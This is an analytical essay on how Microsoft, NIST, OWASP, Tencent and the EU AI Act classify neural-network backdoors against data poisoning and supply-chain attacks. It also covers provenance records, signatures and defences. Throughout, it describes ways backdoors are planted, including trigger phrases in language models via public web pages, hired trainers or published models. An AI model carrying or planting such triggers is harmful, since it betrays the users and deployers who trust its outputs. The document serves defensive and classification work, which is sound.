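A user who cannot check the data or test the model properly can still ask where it came from. To sign a model, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. This is stronger evidence than a matching hash on a web page, because an attacker who replaces both the file and the page still lacks the key needed to sign the new file. Neither a signature nor a hash is evidence that the publisher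 is honest, and a signature may come from someone who stole the key.

A provenance record lists the datasets, code and earlier models that went into a new model. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the record shows which models to withdraw. But its entries are only claims, and signing the record just establishes who made them.

Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks alongside other safeguards. They give the example of large datasets whose files are spread across many web domains. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and change the files there, but a hash recorded when the dataset was assembled would expose the change.

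The strongest kind of record would be a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and that producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. It would suit a customer who only rents computing power, but a customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

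### Which class each defence follows

How researchers classify backdoors tends to match what their defence examines. Tran and colleagues, who inspect training data, call backdoors a new form of data poisoning. Wang and colleagues inspect finished models and treat backdoors as distinct from poisoning. They count it as poisoning when an attacker makes a network label a picture of Barack Obama as Bill Gates, and reserve "backdoor" for a pattern that changes the answer on many inputs. TrojAI also focused on finished models and left the search for poisoned data largely outside its scope.

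| Defence | Class it follows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the training data | Data poisoning | Backdoors planted without changing the data |
| Searching the model for a trigger | Backdoors, however planted | Poisoning without a trigger |
| Provenance records and signatures | Neither; they concern the supply chain | Dishonest or mistaken suppliers |

The practical argument for a separate class is therefore only partly right. Defences that protect overall accuracy do miss backdoors, but spectral signatures, an ordinary defence against poisoning, catch many of them. Backdoor defences can also miss other kinds of poisoning. Zhu, Ning and colleagues observe that detectors which look for a trigger fail when an attacker has targeted one or a few particular inputs without using a trigger.

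The case for a separate entry is strong for people who download models. If a threat list mentions backdoors only under data poisoning, the defence they find there will be to inspect a dataset they do not have.

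## Where Microsoft, NIST and others placed backdoors in their lists of attacks

In November 2019, Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019). It lists poisoning (entry 2), attacks on the supply chain (entry 9) and backdoors (entry 10) separately, so a reader could look for backdoor attacks under more than one entry. Microsoft's security response team has since put backdoors under poisoning, and NIST also puts them there.

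### Three entries in the 2019 list

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. When they tried out their framework, they noticed that developers and lawyers tended to translate each machine learning failure into a familiar software attack, such as data theft. They therefore tried to show how machine learning failures differ from traditional software attacks.

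"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" lists 17 failures, of which 11 are deliberate attacks and six are accidents. For each attack, it records whether the attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether it violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization".

| Entry | What the attacker does | What it compromises | Violates access or authorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
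| 2. Poisoning attack | Contaminates the training phase to get an intended result | Integrity | No |
| 9. Attacking the ML supply chain | Compromises a model that other people download | Integrity | Yes |
| 10. Backdoor ML | Provides a model with behaviour that a specific trigger activates | Confidentiality and integrity | Yes |

The answer in the last column is "No" for attacks 1 to 7 and "Yes" for attacks 8 to 11, though Siva Kumar and colleagues do not say that they ordered the list this way. This column is the closest the list comes to a rule for separating backdoors from poisoning.

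The definition in entry 10 follows *BadNets* almost word for word, including the phrase "which we will refer to as the backdoor trigger". It also adopts the paper's threat model. Gu and colleagues started with a user who outsources training, so entry 10 requires a malicious party to do some or all of the training. This excludes an insider like the one Chen and colleagues imagined, who adds false photographs to an employer's dataset.

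Entry 9 also draws on *BadNets*. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the mismatched hash in the Caffe Model Zoo as a sign of tampering, whereas Gu and colleagues had suspected a forgotten update. Siva Kumar and colleagues also mention an attacker who adds malicious code to a popular model, so the entry covers harmful software as well as learned backdoors.

This may be the first supply chain entry in a published list of attacks on machine learning. NIST's draft taxonomy from the previous month has none.

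### Does planting a backdoor violate access rules?

Another version of the document has a column explaining the answers about access. For poisoning, Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that the attacker needs no special privileges, citing Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Anyone with a Twitter account could send Tay messages, and malicious messages arrived in the same way as ordinary ones.

They argue that supply chain attacks and backdoors involve a trusted party misusing its access to cause harm, but they are less certain than their "Yes" suggests. They write that whether a backdoor counts as a violation may depend on the contract between the trainer and the customer, and that backdoors may not fit existing law. They also ask whether a repository fails in its duty of care if it does not check its models, whether US anti-hacking law covers someone who tampers with a model, and whether a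 developer who unknowingly uses a tampered model is liable to customers.

The argument about trust does not quite match the column's heading, which concerns authorization. A hired trainer has permission to set every weight in the network, so a trainer who sets them maliciously betrays the customer's trust, and perhaps breaks a contract, but does not bypass any access control. Somebody who sends abuse to Tay is also misusing legitimate access. The difference, which is useful to a defender, seems to be that the customer relied on the trainer, while nobody relied on a stranger on Twitter.

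The rule is harder to apply to public data. Suppose an attacker publishes web pages like the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, and a developer collects them to train a language model. Anyone may publish a web page, and the developer never gave the attacker special trust. By the reasoning for entry 2, there is no access violation, but the resulting model has a backdoor.

In the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues, entry 10 can consistently be read as covering only backdoors from a malicious provider, which leaves this attack under poisoning in entry 2. But entry 2 covers only targeted and indiscriminate poisoning, and a backdoor is not quite either. Someone who looks up "backdoor" in the list would also get the impression that only suppliers plant them.

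The rule has exceptions in the other direction too. In a companion guide, Siva Kumar and three Microsoft colleagues illustrate data poisoning with a company that trains models on market data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the site and changes the data. The break-in is a violation of access, although the 2019 list has "No" for poisoning.

The table below compares the answers in the list with the answers that its stated reasons seem to support.

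| Attack | Closest entry | Answer in the list | Answer the reasons support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing pages with a trigger, which a developer later collects | 2 | No | No |
| Adding false photographs as a member of the data team | 2 | No | Yes, because a trusted party misuses its access |
| Breaking into a website to change data that a developer collects | 2 | No | Yes |
| Planting a backdoor as a hired trainer | 10 | Yes | Yes, but it may depend on the contract |
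| Breaking into a repository and replacing a model | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Uploading one's own backdoored model to a public hub | 9 or 10 | Yes | Unclear, because anyone may upload a model |

The list also uses "integrity" inconsistently. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as an assurance that only authorized parties can modify the system, so an attack that violates no authorization cannot compromise it. Yet they record poisoning as compromising integrity without violating authorization. They were probably using the word there in the looser sense common in machine learning research, where it means that the model gives the right answers.

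In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling (working out in advance what could go wrong with a system), welcomed Microsoft's work and called the problem hard, but he criticised the access column. His example was entry 1, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier reads a normal scan as abnormal. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that this takes no special privileges. Shostack pointed out that after altering the image, the attacker still has to put it back into the hospital's image store, which normally takes special privileges. Altering the file is also tampering, a traditional kind of misuse.

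He suggested drawing a diagram of the system that shows where the attacker is, or defining "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely. Either would also help with poisoning. Besides Tay, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a medical dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. Anyone could talk to Tay, but an outsider could hardly add records to a hospital's dataset without getting past some kind of control. The same attack can therefore get a "Yes" or a "No" depending on where the data is kept.

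Shostack also asked, but did not decide, whether the new attacks needed a new list or could fit into STRIDE, an established set of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

### How Microsoft rated the entries

Microsoft published two companion documents in the same month. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) took the entries from the list and gave most of them a severity rating, a comparison with traditional attacks and advice.

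| Threat | Severity | Traditional comparison | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted data poisoning | Critical | A computer on the network infected with a trojan | Watch for unusual changes in the training data and remove suspect examples |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Important | Denial of service by a logged-in user | The same |
| Attacking the ML supply chain | Critical | An app store that unknowingly hosts malware | Use fewer outside models and datasets, and control access to them |
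| Backdoor machine learning | Critical | A compromised software update system | Train sensitive models in-house, and use catalogued or trusted data |

The advice for each attack is a better reason for separate entries than the severity ratings, which are the same for backdoors and targeted poisoning. A company that follows the advice on poisoning will inspect its data, while one that follows the advice on backdoors will reconsider whom it hires to train its models. Marshall and colleagues add that by the time someone discovers a backdoor, the damage is done, and the customer can no longer trust the model or any training data from that provider.

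They describe a backdoor as the work of a malicious provider who "tampers with training data" and delivers a trojaned model. The method is data poisoning, but backdoors get a separate entry because of who carries out the attack. Their comparison with a trojan appears under targeted poisoning instead.

The other companion is a "bug bar", a guide for deciding how urgently to deal with a reported flaw. Siva Kumar and colleagues say it rates each threat, for example as critical or important. The current web version has no ratings and refers readers to a later Microsoft classification for severity levels, so the ratings above come from the threat modeling guide.

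The bug bar by Marshall and colleagues has a row called "Backdoored Algorithm from Malicious ML Provider", but the row describes a provider who recovers a customer's private training data, such as faces and texts, which was entry 8 in the original list. Its name roughly matches entry 10, but it doesn't mention a trigger, so it would not help someone handling a report about a sticker that fools a classifier.

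### Microsoft's later classification

In August 2023 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, announced a different scheme in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The scheme sorts flaws by what they let an attacker do: manipulate individual responses, manipulate the model during training, or infer private information from the model.

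Microsoft divides manipulation during training into data poisoning and model poisoning. Data poisoning means changing the training data beforehand, and model poisoning means tampering with the architecture, the training code or the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Backdoors have no category of their own, but Microsoft treats the ability to insert one during training as poisoning if the person reporting it can show that the backdoor persists in the final model and that specific inputs can trigger it. This requirement resembles the second condition in *BadNets*, but Microsoft does not require the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

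Directly changing the stored weights of a trained model counts as tampering, one of Microsoft's existing categories. This partly carries out Shostack's idea of fitting the new attacks into the old types, but it splits backdoors between two categories, because a backdoor planted through the training code counts as poisoning.

Microsoft does not explain why backdoors lost the separate place they had in 2019. The most likely reason is that its staff use the scheme to judge flaws in Microsoft products, such as a way for strangers to alter training data. A dishonest supplier is a serious danger to a customer, but it is not a bug that somebody can report and Microsoft can fix. To judge a reported flaw, it makes sense to ask what it let the attacker change and whether the change affected the model.

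By November 2024 the classification had a single row for "Model Poisoning or Data Poisoning". Microsoft's example is an attacker who adds poisoned records to a dataset to introduce a backdoor. Microsoft rates the attack critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content, and low if the attack affects only the attacker. The 2023 announcement had excluded flaws that affected only the attacker. Marshall and colleagues had based their ratings on the kind of attack, so an indiscriminate attack ranked below a targeted one. Microsoft's later rating depends on who could be harmed, which seems more useful for triage.

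Microsoft's website still has both the 2019 list, where backdoors are separate from poisoning, and the newer classification, where they are a type of poisoning.

### From no entry to several at NIST

NIST released its draft taxonomy on 30 October 2019, more than two years after *BadNets* first appeared. It has no entry for backdoors, trojans or the supply chain, and its glossary of 104 terms includes "one pixel attack" but not "backdoor". Tabassi and colleagues had reviewed more than a dozen surveys and kept the themes and terms that seemed most common, which may be why the draft omits a fairly new attack.

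The draft's three main branches are attacks, defences and consequences. Tabassi and colleagues separated consequences from attacks because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. A backdoor would therefore have to go under both attacks and consequences. Its method would come under poisoning, either as false training data or as "logic corruption", the term Papernot and colleagues had used for tampering with the learning algorithm. Its result would come under misclassification.

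The draft comes close to describing a backdoor without naming one. It lists a consequence called source-target misclassification, in which a specific input gets a particular wrong label, and gives the example of a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. Gu and colleagues had produced the same mistake with a sticker, but the draft does not mention a trigger. Its main definition of poisoning, an attempt to increase the number of misclassified examples, also fits poorly with a model that stays accurate unless a trigger is present.

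The defences have a similar gap. For attacks on training, Tabassi and colleagues list encrypting the data, removing harmful examples and using statistical methods that limit the influence of outliers, but none of these deals with a finished model.

A new draft replaced the old one in March 2023 and listed "trojan attack, backdoor attack" among its keywords (NIST, 2023). NIST's finished 2023 edition had a section on supply chain attacks against generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The section covered poisoning and deserialization vulnerabilities, flaws that can let a file run malicious code when a program loads it.

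The March 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) no longer has a heading for deserialization. It leaves attacks that resemble traditional hacking to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Its keywords no longer include "trojan" or "backdoor", although backdoors still have a subsection. As of early December 2026, NIST's publication page listed no later edition.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They define poisoning broadly, as an attack during the training stage. They place supply-chain attacks differently depending on the type of system.

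| Type of AI system | Main heading | Entries under it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive, such as a classifier | Poisoning attacks | Availability poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning, with supply chain attacks under model poisoning |
| Generative, such as a chatbot | Supply chain attacks | Data poisoning and model poisoning, either of which can plant a backdoor |

Supply-chain attacks are a subheading of poisoning for classifiers, but the order is reversed for chatbots. The stated reason for the reversal is that developers of generative systems commonly build on third-party models. That is true, but Gu and colleagues had described the same practice among developers of image classifiers.

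Vassilev and colleagues also classify the four kinds of poisoning for predictive systems inconsistently. They say they sort these by the attacker's objective, which works for availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning, but model poisoning is a method. They acknowledge elsewhere that it can produce either a targeted attack or a backdoor. As a result, two well-known attacks from 2017 with similar effects are in different subsections. *BadNets* is under backdoor poisoning, while the Purdue group's attack on published networks is under model poisoning.

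Vassilev and colleagues include malicious changes to a network's architecture in NIST's category of backdoor poisoning, even though these changes need no poisoned data. They also describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, but that description is too narrow to cover the architectural changes.

NIST's index numbers the attacks and groups them mainly by the attacker's goal. Backdoor poisoning, number 023, comes under integrity violations for both predictive and generative AI. For generative AI it also appears under privacy, which makes sense because a trigger could make a chatbot reveal confidential information. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. In June 2025 NIST reported an unspecified error on the page where the index begins, so details of the index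 may change.

Despite these problems, the 2025 edition is much more useful to someone worried about backdoors than the 2019 draft. It lists defences specifically for backdoor poisoning, including methods that reconstruct a trigger and methods that inspect the finished model. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues also recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm the model's outputs can do.

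Vassilev and colleagues also include a section on real-world poisoning, which covers Tay, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and near-copies of a ransomware program that attackers submitted to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. None of the descriptions includes a trigger.

### Other lists and European law

The Chinese technology company Tencent divides the subject more finely than Microsoft or NIST do. Its AI security matrix has separate entries for data poisoning, backdoors planted through data, backdoors planted through training, and the supply chain. The security consultancy NCC Group separates trojaned models from backdoor attacks, although most researchers treat the two terms as synonyms.

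OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, mentions backdoors in two of the ten entries in its 2025 list for language model applications, one on the supply chain and the other on "data and model poisoning". A downloaded model with a backdoor therefore belongs under both.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has legal force, unlike the other lists. Article 15(5), on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, defined as manipulation of the training dataset, and model poisoning, defined as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". It also names adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but does not mention backdoors.

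A backdoor in a downloaded model that a company fine-tunes is therefore model poisoning under the Act. The Act is less clear about a backdoor that a hired trainer adds by editing the weights of a finished model, because the trainer has not touched the dataset and the finished model is not a component used in training. The term "model flaws" may be broad enough to cover it.

The phrase "model poisoning" has at least three official meanings. Microsoft uses it for tampering with the architecture, code or settings during training, and the EU uses it for tampering with a pretrained component. NIST uses it for direct changes to a trained model, for corrupted updates in federated learning, and for malicious models or components from a supplier. A supplier and a customer who both promise to guard against model poisoning may mean different attacks.

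### One backdoor under different headings

The lists are easier to compare using one example, a language model that misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An attacker might have planted this backdoor through public web pages, as a hired trainer, or in a pretrained model published for others to download. Some placements below are inferences from the lists' definitions, because the lists do not discuss every case.

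| List | Public web pages | Hired trainer | Published pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Berkman Klein, 2019 | Poisoning | Backdoor ML | Attacking the ML supply chain |
| NIST draft, 2019 | Poisoning, through false data | Poisoning, through false data or logic corruption | No clear entry; logic corruption is the closest |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Data poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning or tampering | No clear entry |
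| NIST, 2025 | Data poisoning, as a supply chain attack | Data or model poisoning, as a supply chain attack | Model poisoning, as a supply chain attack |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Data poisoning | Data poisoning if the trainer corrupted the data; otherwise unclear | Model poisoning |

All five lists put a backdoor planted through public web pages under some form of poisoning. They differ when the attacker trains or supplies the model, the situation *BadNets* described. Only the 2019 list from Microsoft and the Berkman Klein Center puts any of these attacks under an entry for backdoors, and it does so only when the attacker is a hired trainer.
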